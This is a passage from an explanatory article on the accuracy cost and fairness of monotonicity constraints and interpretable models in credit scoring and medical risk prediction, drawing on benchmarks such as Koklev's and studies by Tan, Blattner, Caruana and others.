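The more accurate model approves 26 applicants who repay instead of 26 who default. If the lender loses $5,000 on each default and earns $500 on each repaid loan, this is worth 26 × $5,500 = $143,000, or about $14 million for a lender with a million applicants. The 26 who repay also get loans they would otherwise have been denied. A readable model would give up these gains, but it could offer recourse to the other 1,806 applicants.

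The calculation counts only the net change, and the number of people who get a different decision can be much larger. Suppose two models both have an AUC of 0.75, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9 among repayers and also among defaulters. Under the same assumptions, a lender that replaced one with the other would make the same number of mistakes but reach a different decision on roughly 1,150 of the 10,000 applicants. The AUC doesn't identify these applicants or measure whether they could change the decision.

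The AUC also doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities are right on average. In the credit benchmark, TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression was off by 0.08 points. Baesens and colleagues consider this a minor issue for approving loans but a serious one for managing a bank's overall risk. A lender can correct it with a separate calibration step.

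### Text, images and other rich data

The case for simple models is weakest when the raw data has no meaningful features. A short rule list can use a patient's age, but no short list of rules about individual pixels could recognise a tumour. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. In lending, Baesens and colleagues note that deep learning has done well with text and with data on how borrowers are connected. If a lender starts to use such data, its scorecard may therefore fall further behind deep learning.

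High accuracy on rich data can also be misleading. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. A network that relies on such a clue may do well in tests at one hospital but badly at another with different equipment.

### Simple models or targeted audits?

Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The first would ban a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The second, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Neither rule would force anyone to accept a less accurate model.

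In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue against allowing only models simple enough to be fully transparent. They consider a regulator whose aims differ from a lender's, for example because it also wants similar approval rates across ethnic groups. The regulator can't understand a whole complex model, but it can check a short summary. It chooses a few features, runs a linear regression of the model's scores on them, and requires the resulting weights to match targets it has set.

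Let f be the scoring function the lender prefers and g the one the regulator prefers. Blattner and colleagues prove that, for disagreements of this kind, auditing a complex model is better for the regulator than requiring a simple one exactly when

error in summarising f − g < error in summarising g

where each error is what remains after the best linear summary. In other words, an audit is better if the disagreement is easier to describe than the ideal model. Simple models are better if the two sides disagree a lot in complicated ways, or if a simple model would be nearly ideal anyway.

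The test used data on about 300,000 American credit card holders, with 518 features each. The simple model was a linear regression on five features, and the complex one used boosted trees. A general audit checked the five features that best predicted default, and a targeted audit checked the five that best predicted membership of an ethnic minority.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Mean squared error |
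|---|---|---|
| **Boosted trees, no audit** | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| **Five-feature linear model** | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| **Boosted trees, general audit** | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| **Boosted trees, targeted audit** | 0.0 points | 0.103 |

With either audit, the boosted trees were more accurate and more equal than the simple model. A second experiment shows how lower accuracy can affect lending. In a simulated healthy economy, the lender approved 63% of eventual defaulters with the simple model and 53% with unaudited boosted trees. It also approved fewer of the people who would repay, 88% instead of 90%.

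This is good evidence against limiting lenders to five features, but weaker evidence against readable models in general. A linear regression on all 518 features had an error of 0.096, so about 85% of the simple model's extra error came from dropping features and 15% from giving up trees. Nobody could easily read 518 weights, but a readable model could use more than five features, and the comparison doesn't include an additive model with, say, 30 curves.

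The audits also serve the regulator, not the applicant. Blattner and colleagues measure accuracy, approval gaps and performance in a downturn, but place no value on a person's ability to understand or change a decision. A targeted audit could remove the gap in approval rates and still leave every refused applicant guessing what to do next. The regulator also has to know in advance what to look for, whereas anyone who reads a published scorecard can notice a problem nobody thought to check for.

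## How much accuracy do monotonicity constraints cost?

A lender can make its boosted trees monotonic instead of replacing them with a less accurate readable model. On large consumer-credit datasets, monotonicity constraints typically lower the AUC by 0.2% or less. The loss can be much larger when developers constrain dozens of overlapping features or set constraints in the wrong direction.

### Measuring the price

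Petr Koklev's December 2025 benchmark, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, is the broadest test in credit. Koklev trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models with and without constraints on five public datasets. For both versions of each model, Koklev used the same training and test data and chose settings from the same list, which had 625 combinations for most datasets. Koklev took the direction of each constraint from domain knowledge and earlier research, checked it against the training data, and left features with ambiguous effects unconstrained.

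The price of monotonicity is the relative loss in a measure of performance. For the AUC, it is

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints

If constraints lower the AUC from 0.780 to 0.775, the relative loss of accuracy is 0.005 / 0.780, or 0.64%. A negative loss means the constraints helped. In the bladder cancer study, the AUC rose from 0.718 to 0.723, a loss of −0.7%. For measures such as the Brier score, where lower is better, the relative loss is the percentage increase in the score.

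Percentage losses in AUC look smaller than they are because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. A model with an AUC of 0.75 is only 0.25 better than guessing, so losing 1% of its AUC removes 3% of its advantage.

To estimate the uncertainty, Koklev used a paired bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random samples with replacement from the test cases and calculating the drop in accuracy on each one. An unusually easy or hard sample affects both models, so most of its effect cancels out of the difference between them. The table shows average drops across the three libraries.

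| Dataset | Cases | Constrained features | AUC price | Brier price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lending Club** | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| **Give Me Some Credit** | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| **German credit** | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| **Taiwan credit cards** | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| **Polish bankruptcy** | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

The Lending Club result is the most reassuring for lenders. Koklev trained those models on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018, so the loss of accuracy stayed close to zero even on later borrowers. The German result is much less certain because the test data had only 300 cases. CatBoost's AUC there was 0.5% higher with constraints, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.8% to a gain of 1.9%.

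The choice of library made little difference. The constraints reduced AUC by an average of 0.6% for CatBoost and 0.9% for each of the others. In 10 of the 15 combinations of dataset and library, the interval excluded zero, so most of the losses are probably real, if small. However, Koklev split each dataset into training and test data only once, so the intervals reflect chance variation in the test cases but not in the training cases.

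### Why ranking can survive while probabilities suffer

On the Polish company bankruptcy data, the Brier score worsened five times as much as the AUC in relative terms. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks the companies, while the Brier score depends on the predicted probabilities.

Suppose one of ten companies goes bankrupt. One model gives that company an 80% chance of bankruptcy and each of the others 5%. A second model gives it 40% and each of the others 5%. Both models have an AUC of 1 because they rank the companies perfectly, but the Brier score worsens from 0.006 with the first to 0.038 with the second. Monotonicity constraints could also worsen the Brier score without changing the AUC, by ruling out some of the unusual combinations of features that let a model make confident predictions.

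The ranking of the Polish companies also got worse by more than the AUC suggests. Koklev reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged companies that actually go bankrupt as the threshold varies. It fell by 13.6% to 16.4%, depending on the library.

When the outcome is rare, such a fall may barely change the AUC. Only about 150 of the 3,151 companies in the test data went bankrupt. If 60 healthy companies move above a failing one at the top of the ranking, the failing company still ranks above 98% of healthy companies, so the AUC hardly changes. But an analyst who examined only the 50 riskiest companies would now miss it. Recalibration adjusts the probabilities without changing their order, so it could fix the overcautious predictions in the ten-company example but not this problem.

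### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. Bias is the error that would remain if one averaged the predictions of a model trained on many different samples, and variance is how much those predictions would differ. A true constraint reduces variance because it stops the model from learning reversals that arise by chance, while a false constraint adds bias.

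Suppose 12% of lower earners and 10% of higher earners default, and a lender estimates both rates from 100 past borrowers in each group. In about a third of such samples, higher earners will appear to be the riskier group. Say the lender observes rates of 9% for lower earners and 13% for higher earners. If it requires that higher earners never be rated riskier, the closest permitted estimates are 11% for both groups. This reduces the error in each estimate from three percentage points to one. In general, moving estimates to the nearest values that satisfy a true ordering never increases their total squared error.

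Now suppose the lender imposes the same constraint but the truth is the reverse, with default rates of 10% for lower earners and 12% for higher earners. Treating the sampling errors as normally distributed gives the following typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points:

| | 100 borrowers per group | 10,000 borrowers per group |
|---|---|---|
| **No constraint** | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| **True constraint** | 2.8 | 0.3 |
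| **False constraint** | 2.8 | 1.0 |

With 10,000 borrowers per group, the true constraint makes no difference because the data already show the right order. The false constraint holds both estimates near 11%, and more data will not correct them.

With 100 borrowers per group, however, the false constraint helps almost as much as the true one, because chance variation is larger than the real difference between the groups. A small study in which constraints don't reduce accuracy is therefore weak evidence that their directions are right. The German data and the bladder cancer study, which had 435 patients, both have this limitation. The Lending Club result is stronger evidence, because a seriously wrong constraint would probably have measurably reduced the accuracy of a model trained on more than 800,000 loans.

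### Why were the Polish constraints expensive?

Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of this size. This fits the pattern in the table, but the explanation is incomplete because correct constraints tend to help most when data are scarce. Some of the directions may have been wrong, or the software may have excluded monotonic models that would have fitted well. All three libraries had similar losses, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one library.

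At least one of the constraint directions is doubtful. Koklev required the predicted risk of bankruptcy never to fall as the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity rises. A company that owes more than it owns has negative equity, so its ratio is negative if it has any long-term liabilities. The model must therefore rate that company as no riskier than an otherwise identical solvent one.

Other constraints are hard to interpret because the features overlap. Koklev constrained the model so that an increase in either gross profit or net profit, each as a share of assets, never raises the predicted risk. But if gross profit rises and net profit stays the same, other costs must have risen too, and it isn't obvious that the company is safer.

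### Reversing the constraints

Koklev also trained XGBoost with its constraints deliberately reversed, so that a higher income, for example, could never lower the estimated risk. This measured how much accuracy the model loses when constraints point the wrong way.

| Dataset | AUC price, intended directions | AUC price, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| **Lending Club** | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| **Give Me Some Credit** | 0.2% | 21.2% |
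| **German credit** | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| **Taiwan credit cards** | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| **Polish bankruptcy** | 2.3% | about 3.7% |

The average loss in accuracy rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. The loss on Give Me Some Credit would lower an AUC from 0.86 to 0.68. These results show that XGBoost enforced the constraints, and they support the intended constraint directions on the two largest datasets.

The effect of reversed constraints on accuracy depends heavily on how much information the constrained features hold. A model that can't lower the predicted risk as income rises will mostly ignore income, so reversing a constraint is often similar to deleting the feature. The Give Me Some Credit constraints covered all three counts of late payments, which are hard to replace. On the Polish data, the 23 unconstrained ratios probably contain much of the same information as the constrained ones, so the small increase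 there neither confirms nor refutes the intended directions.

Koklev reversed the constraints together, so the test doesn't show the effect of a single mistake. One wrong direction among 41 might barely change the AUC and still lead to bad advice for everyone who tried to improve that feature.

### Is this the right comparison?

Tan argues that comparing constrained with unconstrained models is the wrong test for lenders that already use monotonic ones. A lender that feeds summaries such as average and maximum card use into boosted trees with monotonicity constraints is already guaranteed a monotonic model, so it needs to know which monotonic model is most accurate.

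Tan tested this with simulated histories of 24 time steps, using 50,000 borrowers for training and 10,000 for testing, and repeated each experiment five times. Tan's own model is a small neural network that keeps two running figures, a weighted average that favours recent values and the highest value so far:

eₜ = α·eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ) and mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

Here xₜ is the borrower's exposure at time t, such as card use. The network learns the weight α, which is between 0 and 1, and the rising curves g₁ and g₂. The final score can only rise with e and m.

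Tan first made the usual comparison, with an unconstrained LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences. Across five ways of generating defaults, the monotonic network's AUC was between 0.0004 lower and 0.0023 higher. The largest loss was from 0.8402 to 0.8397, a relative drop of 0.06%. The unconstrained networks predicted a lower risk when exposure increased in about 40% of tests, some of which were designed to find violations. Penalising violations during training reduced this only to about 35%. The monotonic network had no violations in 128,724 tests.

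This is close to a best case for the monotonic network, because Tan generated the defaults from similar weighted averages and maximums. But the experiments also identify two costs that are easy to blame on monotonicity:

- **A model that is too simple.** A version with only four parameters lost 0.0093 in AUC, or 1.1%, when each extra unit of exposure mattered less than the one before. It could represent only straight lines. A monotonic network with 84 parameters had no such loss.
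- **Training that stops too early.** Constrained networks can learn more slowly. When Tan stopped every network after 100 passes through a small training set, the monotonic network no longer came out ahead of the other monotonic models.

### Comparing monotonic models with each other

Tan then compared the network with LightGBM models that were also monotonic. One used 12 standard summaries of each history, and another used the 24 raw values. The table shows their AUCs for four causes of default.

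| What determines the risk | Tan's network | Trees on summaries | Trees on raw values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average weighted towards recent values** | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| **Longest unbroken run above a limit** | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| **Values early in the history** | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.760 |
| **Lowest value in the history** | 0.774 | 0.682 | 0.779 |

The network has a slight advantage in the first row. In the other three rows, its two running figures omit some relevant information, and the trees on raw values came within about 0.01 of the best achievable AUC. However, the trees need a lot of data. With only 1,000 training borrowers, they fell 0.018 behind the network when risk depended on both recent and peak exposure.

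In these simulations, a poor choice of monotonic model could lower AUC by more than 0.09, while requiring monotonicity barely lowered it. The figures depend on how Tan simulated the data, and Tan acknowledges that synthetic data can't establish how often real defaults follow such patterns.

Tan's argument is convincing for a lender that already has a monotonic system, but a lender deciding whether to add constraints still needs a comparison like Koklev's. Tan's design also can't measure any accuracy lost by excluding trend features, because it excludes them from every model.

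Tan's companion study, which uses five large real credit datasets, suggests that strict limits on features can reduce accuracy substantially. When the final model could use only summaries that are easy to audit, it lost accuracy, and adding the learned features recovered only about 5% of the loss. When the model could use a large set of hand-made features without constraints, the learned features added nothing. A lender that wants the stricter guarantee for applicants should therefore expect to lose more accuracy than in Koklev's benchmark, which constrained features in the form the datasets provided.

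### Neural networks and data outside credit

Recent monotonic networks achieve similar results on shared benchmarks. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, the new design was 65.49% accurate on loan defaults, compared with 65.47% for a smoothed min-max network. The designs in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* were almost as close on the loan data. Differences were larger outside credit. The new design was 89.6% accurate on heart disease and 68.7% on chest X-rays, compared with 91.3% and 70.1% for the best smoothed min-max networks.

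All of these models are monotonic, so the results don't show how much the guarantee reduces accuracy. The paper also tests an unconstrained network on artificial functions that rise with every input. With six inputs, the median squared error was 0.05 for the monotonic network and 16,063 for the unconstrained one. The true values all lie between 0 and 1, so the unconstrained network failed completely. This is an extreme example of how a constraint can prevent overfitting when it holds for the function being learned, but a better-tuned unconstrained network might have done much better.

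Penalties, which encourage monotonicity without guaranteeing it, have less predictable effects on accuracy. *DIM* (2025) tested a penalty on several networks, using features such as commuter numbers and job density. For one commuting feature, the simplest network's squared error fell from 14.4 to 12.3 with a light penalty but rose to 21.0 with a heavier one. A deeper network's error instead rose from 23.7 to 26.2 with the light penalty and fell to 19.0 with the heavier one. A developer who tried only one network and one penalty could conclude either that monotonicity improves accuracy or that it harms it.

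### What public datasets can't show

Koklev warns that public datasets may differ from lenders' own data in quality, features and how they change over time. The five datasets in the benchmark have eight to 64 features, whereas the American credit records that Blattner and colleagues used have 518. A lender with hundreds of overlapping features could face the same difficulties as in the Polish data, even with far more cases.

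Public loan data also tend to cover only people who got credit. Monotonicity constraints could reduce accuracy by a different amount for refused applicants, who are the most likely to need recourse.

Economic change can affect accuracy more than the constraints do. In one experiment on real mortgages, Tan trained models on loans from a boom and tested them on loans from a crisis, and default rates differed sevenfold between the two periods. Whether the learned monotonic features helped or hurt depended on the random starting point of training. They helped reliably only when the network also adjusted its running figures to economic conditions, which raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.013 on loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac.

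A lender can measure how much accuracy it loses on its own portfolio by training its model with and without monotonicity constraints and testing both versions on more recent loans. It should compare the predicted probabilities and the results for the riskiest cases as well as the AUC. Removing one constraint at a time would also help it find any that cause most of the loss.

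## When is a monotonicity constraint mistaken or unfair?

The people a model assesses rarely choose the direction of its constraints. Usually, a developer or an expert in the field chooses a direction because they expect the outcome to change with the feature in that way. Sivaraman and colleagues, for example, assume that the risk of heart disease rises with cholesterol and blood pressure. A developer may also choose a direction on moral grounds, because it would be wrong to hold something against a person. Facts can show that an expected direction is mistaken, but they can't settle a moral choice in the same way.

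### Relationships that fall and then rise

Some features have no single favourable direction. *Body-mass index and all-cause mortality* (2016) pooled data from 239 studies on four continents. Its main analysis covered almost four million people who had never smoked, had no known chronic disease and survived the first five years of follow-up. The table compares their death rates with the rate at a body mass index of 22.5 to 25.

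| Body mass index | Relative death rate |
|---|---|
| **15 to 18.5** | 1.51 |
| **18.5 to 20** | 1.13 |
| **20 to 25** | 1.00 |
| **25 to 27.5** | 1.07 |
| **27.5 to 30** | 1.20 |
| **30 to 35** | 1.45 |
| **35 to 40** | 1.94 |
| **40 to 60** | 2.76 |

A model that never lets the predicted risk fall as body mass index rises must be wrong about underweight people. Suppose 1.5% of the underweight people in the training data die, compared with 1% of people in the middle range and 1.3% of the heaviest, and these groups make up 5%, 60% and 35% of the data. The closest predictions that satisfy the constraint give the underweight and middle groups the same risk, (5 × 1.5 + 60 × 1) / 65 = 1.04%. This understates the risk to underweight people by almost a third. Because few people are underweight, the constraint would hardly change the model's overall accuracy.

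A developer can avoid this by replacing the feature with two others:

below = max(0, c − BMI) and above = max(0, BMI − c)

where c is the body mass index with the lowest risk. The model can then be monotonic in both, so that moving away from c in either direction never lowers the predicted risk.

Choosing c is difficult. In the pooled study, the BMI with the lowest mortality rose from 22 for people aged 35 to 49 to 24 for those aged 70 to 89. *Impact of Body Mass Index on All-Cause Mortality in Adults* (2024), which combined 82 studies, put it between 25 and 30. Cois (2025), in *Body mass index and mortality in a nationally representative cohort*, found it between 30 and 35 among South African adults. If c is wrong, the constraint has the wrong direction for everyone whose BMI is between the chosen value and the true one.

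These studies may disagree partly because illness makes people lose weight. When the pooled study included smokers, people who were already ill and early deaths, the risk of being underweight looked larger and the risk of moderate obesity less than half as large. *Body Roundness Index and Body Shape Index as Predictors for All‐Cause Mortality* (Kimura, Inoue and Yasunaga, 2026) covered 778,812 Japanese adults, including smokers and people with chronic diseases. The death rate was 83% higher in the thinnest group than in the middle group, but only 26% higher in the heaviest group. Low weight caused by undiagnosed cancer is a useful warning sign, but gaining weight won't cure the cancer. The best curve for predicting deaths may therefore be a poor guide to what a patient should do.

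### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The pneumonia model mentioned earlier is the best-known example of this problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced a readable set of rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

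Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that asthmatic patients have a lower risk only if they get quick and aggressive treatment.

Suppose 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records correctly predicts a 6% risk for asthmatic patients under existing practice. But if the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, asthmatic patients lose the care that kept their risk at 6%, and 20% of them die.

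Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the danger, because those patients also received intensive care. A model that predicted 20% would score worse on such a test, even though 20% is the right figure for deciding whom to send home. The drop in measured accuracy is therefore not a reason to leave this model uncorrected.

### How a readable model exposed the problem

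The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. It knew several ways to correct this, but decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive care and therefore looked safe to send home. Logistic regression also treated asthma as protective, but the team could see the weight and change it.

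Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with some pair terms on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model's curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get care earlier.

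A monotonicity constraint could have stopped even a neural network from treating asthma as protective, but only if someone had thought to constrain asthma's effect. They might well have overlooked chest pain. Constraints are better than readability for ruling out errors people already know about, but worse for finding unexpected ones.

### The right correction depends on the use

Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma curve or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the example above, removing it would give asthmatic patients a predicted risk of about 11%, like everyone else. A constraint that stops asthma from lowering the risk would have much the same effect. Either prediction would be safer than 6%, but still far below the 20% death rate for asthmatic patients treated at home. The records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive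 care, so the 20% figure has to come from medical knowledge or other data.

Removing the asthma curve after training may work better than deleting the asthma feature and retraining the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that because features are correlated, dropping one and retraining can change the other curves. Part of asthma's false protective effect might then shift to wheezing, which is also in the data.

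Some users shouldn't correct the model. Caruana (2022) says this kind of model is good for health insurance providers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current care needs the 6%, and a constraint would make its forecast worse. The correct direction for a feature therefore depends on the decision as well as the data.

### Monotonicity as an ethical rule

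Wang and Gupta want developers to impose some constraints regardless of the data. They call these constraints deontological, meaning rules about how to treat each individual rather than targets for overall results. Besides the rule against penalising good attributes, such as paying a bill early, they propose favouring the less fortunate when all else is equal. For instance, a first-time offender should never get a harsher penalty than a repeat offender for the same crime.

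Unlike targets for overall results, these rules can't fail on new data, and they are easy to explain to people without technical training.

Wang and Gupta tested the idea on three datasets by training additive models with and without constraints. The first three rows give test accuracy, and the last gives AUC.

| Prediction | Constraints | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
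| **Passing the bar exam** | 2 of 2 features | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| **Credit card default, small model** | 1 of 2 features | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| **Credit card default, full model** | 6 of 24 features | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| **Success of school funding requests** | 2 of 28 features | 0.746 | 0.746 |

The bar exam result is weak evidence that constraints are harmless, because 94.86% of the students passed. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would have done almost as well as either of these.

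The small credit model shows why a monotonicity constraint can be useful. Without the constraint, it predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months behind on their bills than among those two or three months behind. This pattern was probably noise, because only 122 people in the training data were at least three months behind.

In the full credit model, accuracy fell by 1.16 percentage points, or about 70 extra mistakes in 6,000 test cases. Wang and Gupta attribute this to chance because accuracy on the training data barely changed. They may be right, but Koklev later found that constraints lowered the AUC by about 1% on the same Taiwanese credit card data, so the loss may be small but real.

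The school funding data came from a website where teachers ask for donations. Wang and Gupta required that a project's score never fall as the school's poverty level or the number of students who would benefit increased. Without these constraints, a model using only these two features favoured some richer schools over poorer ones.

### When the rule conflicts with accuracy

None of these experiments tests the rule where following it has a clear disadvantage. Wang and Gupta accept that it may reduce accuracy if the data are biased. Their example is a made-up model that predicts how highly employers will rate a CV. The ratings fall for candidates with many years of experience because the employers discriminated by age. A constraint that stops the predicted rating from falling with experience makes the predictions less accurate, which is no loss if the ratings were unjust.

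But the same curve could have an innocent explanation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Monotonicity Constraints*, a guide for developers, gives experience and job performance as an example of a relationship that really does rise and then fall, so a constraint reduces accuracy. A developer can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right, and needs evidence about how the employers chose their ratings.

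If the reversal is real, the constraint may harm other people. In the earlier example of a false constraint, the true default rates were 10% for lower earners and 12% for higher earners, but the model predicted about 11% for both. A lender that accepts a risk of up to 10.5% would approve the lower earners if the model had no constraint, but would refuse everyone under the constraint. The higher earners would be refused either way, and the constraint would deny loans to the lower earners even though they were more likely to repay.

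The ethical rule is therefore most convincing when the reversal probably comes from noise or past discrimination, or when the decision is meant to reward effort. A scholarship committee has good reason never to mark a student down for better grades, even if this makes its predictions less accurate. The rule is much less convincing when the decision is meant to identify people in danger. An underweight patient, for example, does not benefit from a model that leaves out the risk of low weight.

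### Serious and less serious faults

An ordinary monotonicity constraint applies to one feature at a time, so it doesn't ensure that a serious fault counts for more than a minor one. Suppose a lender deducts 10 points for each payment 30 to 59 days late and 6 points for each payment at least 60 days late. This rule is monotonic in both features, because an additional late payment of either type always lowers the score. But an applicant whose payment is 50 days late would gain 4 points by waiting another 10 days to pay.

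Pairwise monotonicity rules this out. Chen and Ye introduced it for credit scoring in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022). If a model predicts risk from the number of serious faults, s, and of lesser faults, m, they require

risk(s + k, m) ≥ risk(s, m + k)

for every k above zero. In other words, adding serious faults must raise the risk at least as much as adding the same number of lesser ones. The strong version applies whatever the person's record, and the weak version applies only when s = m. Chen and Ye argue for the strong version when one fault is inherently worse, as with felonies and misdemeanours. They use the weak version for recent and old faults, because a tenth recent late payment may reasonably add less than a first old one.

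The weak version can still reward delay. Chen and Ye trained an additive model on the Give Me Some Credit data that satisfied both it and ordinary monotonicity. Late payments added these amounts to the risk score:

| | One late payment | Two late payments |
|---|---|---|
| **30 to 59 days late** | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **60 to 89 days late** | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| **At least 90 days late** | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Suppose a borrower who already has one payment in each of the last two rows now has another bill 30 days overdue. Paying it at once gives a total of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. Waiting another month makes it a second payment in the middle row instead, and the total is 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. The predicted risk is lower if the borrower waits, because a second payment in the middle row adds only 0.3, while a first payment in the top row adds 0.8.

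An additive model can't generally fix this. For the strong version to hold, every step on the curve for serious faults must be at least as large as every step on the curve for lesser ones. If the serious curve is flat anywhere, the lesser one can't rise at all. Chen and Ye therefore combine the three counts in a single term, which gives the borrower 3.1 for paying now and 3.2 for waiting. The change didn't reduce accuracy: the AUC was 80.2%, compared with 80.0% for the additive model. However, instead of three short curves, people must now read a table with 27 entries to cover up to two late payments of each type. The method also relies on penalties during training, and Chen and Ye say they can't yet certify the result.

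### Should the data decide?

In *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, Chen and Zhang (2023) would require recent faults to count at least as much as old ones, even if the data suggest the opposite. They argue that forgiveness is part of moral life, and that people may behave better if they have a chance to improve. Data about past borrowers can't show how people would respond to a more forgiving rule.

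They also show that data often contradict a true ordering. In a simulation, they created two features that both raised the outcome, with one always raising it more than the other at equal values, and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000 cases. The sample averages broke ordinary monotonicity in 5.4% of the samples for the stronger feature and 21.6% for the weaker one, but they broke pairwise monotonicity in 69.2%. High values were rare in the simulation, as they are for late payments or convictions, and each extra unit raised the outcome less than the one before.

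This is a good reason not to drop a constraint just because a small dataset contradicts it, but such data can't confirm the constraint's direction either. In Chen and Ye's study of 299 heart failure patients, the unconstrained model treated diabetes and high blood pressure as protective, so they required these conditions and anaemia each to count at least as much as smoking. They give no medical evidence for this ranking, and the AUC rose only from 89.8% to 90.6%, which is too little to confirm it with so few patients. As the pneumonia case suggests, diabetes and high blood pressure may also have looked protective because patients with known conditions got closer care. Chen and Zhang set similar constraints for lung surgery while acknowledging that they aren't doctors. In a real hospital, doctors should choose the constraints.

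### Why monotonicity is not group fairness

A monotonic model can treat each person consistently and still produce very unequal results for different groups. Suppose a college admits poorer applicants at a higher rate than richer ones with similar grades:

| | Richer applicants | Poorer applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Admitted with high grades** | 80% | 85% |
| **Admitted with low grades** | 20% | 25% |
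| **Share with high grades** | 70% | 30% |
| **Admitted overall** | 62% | 43% |

The college favours poorer applicants at both grade levels but admits far fewer of them overall, because fewer have high grades. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

Wang and Gupta prove that monotonicity limits such gaps. If the model never favours richer applicants over poorer ones who are otherwise the same, then

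average score of richer group ≤ C × average score of poorer group

where C is the largest ratio between the shares of the two groups with any given profile. Here C is 70% / 30%, or 2.33, so the college could admit up to 2.33 × 43%, or about 100%, of richer applicants. The limit is useless in this case, and means something only when the groups are fairly similar.

In the school funding experiment, monotonicity constraints reduced the largest gap in selection rates that disadvantaged poorer schools. The gap fell from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points in the model with two features, and from 0.75 to 0.26 points in the model with 28. Both gaps were small even without the constraints.

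Equal results across groups don't ensure monotonicity. In one of Wang and Gupta's examples, a sports team accepts all men above a certain height and all women below it. If both groups have the same distribution of heights and the cut-off is the median, the team accepts half of each group, but being taller can only help a man and can only hurt a woman.

Harmless-looking information can also be a proxy for a sensitive characteristic, as Wang and Gupta point out. The hypothetical lender's score never falls as time in the current job increases, but this feature puts people who recently took a break to care for children at a disadvantage. If most of them are women, the score will tend to be lower for women even though it doesn't include gender.

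A simple, monotonic rule can also have different error rates for different groups. For example, a lender might approve everyone who earns at least $50,000 and refuse everyone else. If 80% of the people who would repay in one group earn that much, but only 50% in another, the lender wrongly refuses 20% of reliable borrowers in the first group and 50% in the second.

Finally, a monotonic score can reward improvements that only some people can afford. An applicant with wealthy parents might pay off a credit card in a day, while another with the same income and debt needs two years. Both know that paying it off won't lower their score, but audits of recourse can measure how much harder it is for the second applicant. Similarly, a law school that never penalises a higher entrance test score guarantees that paying for a tutor and retaking the test won't count against anyone, but this guarantee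 most helps applicants who can pay.

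## Does recourse last, and does it improve more than the score?

Even an applicant who is able to make the necessary changes may need a year or more to do so, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. The changes may also raise the score without making the applicant any more likely to repay. Making the model readable and monotonic doesn't remove either problem.

### When the model changes first

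*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) describes people who do everything a lender advised and are refused again because the lender has retrained its model. Lenders can't simply stop retraining, because a model built before a recession or pandemic may predict badly afterwards.

Retraining can change decisions even when the economy doesn't change, because many models fit the same data about equally well. Robust recourse is advice that holds for all, or at least most, of these models.

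Suppose the hypothetical lender's next model might deduct anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 points for each percentage point of card use, instead of 0.5. Under the current model, the refused applicant could reach the threshold of 45 by earning $58,000. If the deduction rises to 0.7, that income gives a score of only 39, and the applicant would need $64,000, a raise of $16,000 instead of $10,000. Cutting card use is the more robust plan, because the score then depends less on the size of the deduction. The current model already requires a cut from 30% to 10%, and a cut to 7% would be enough for any deduction in that range.

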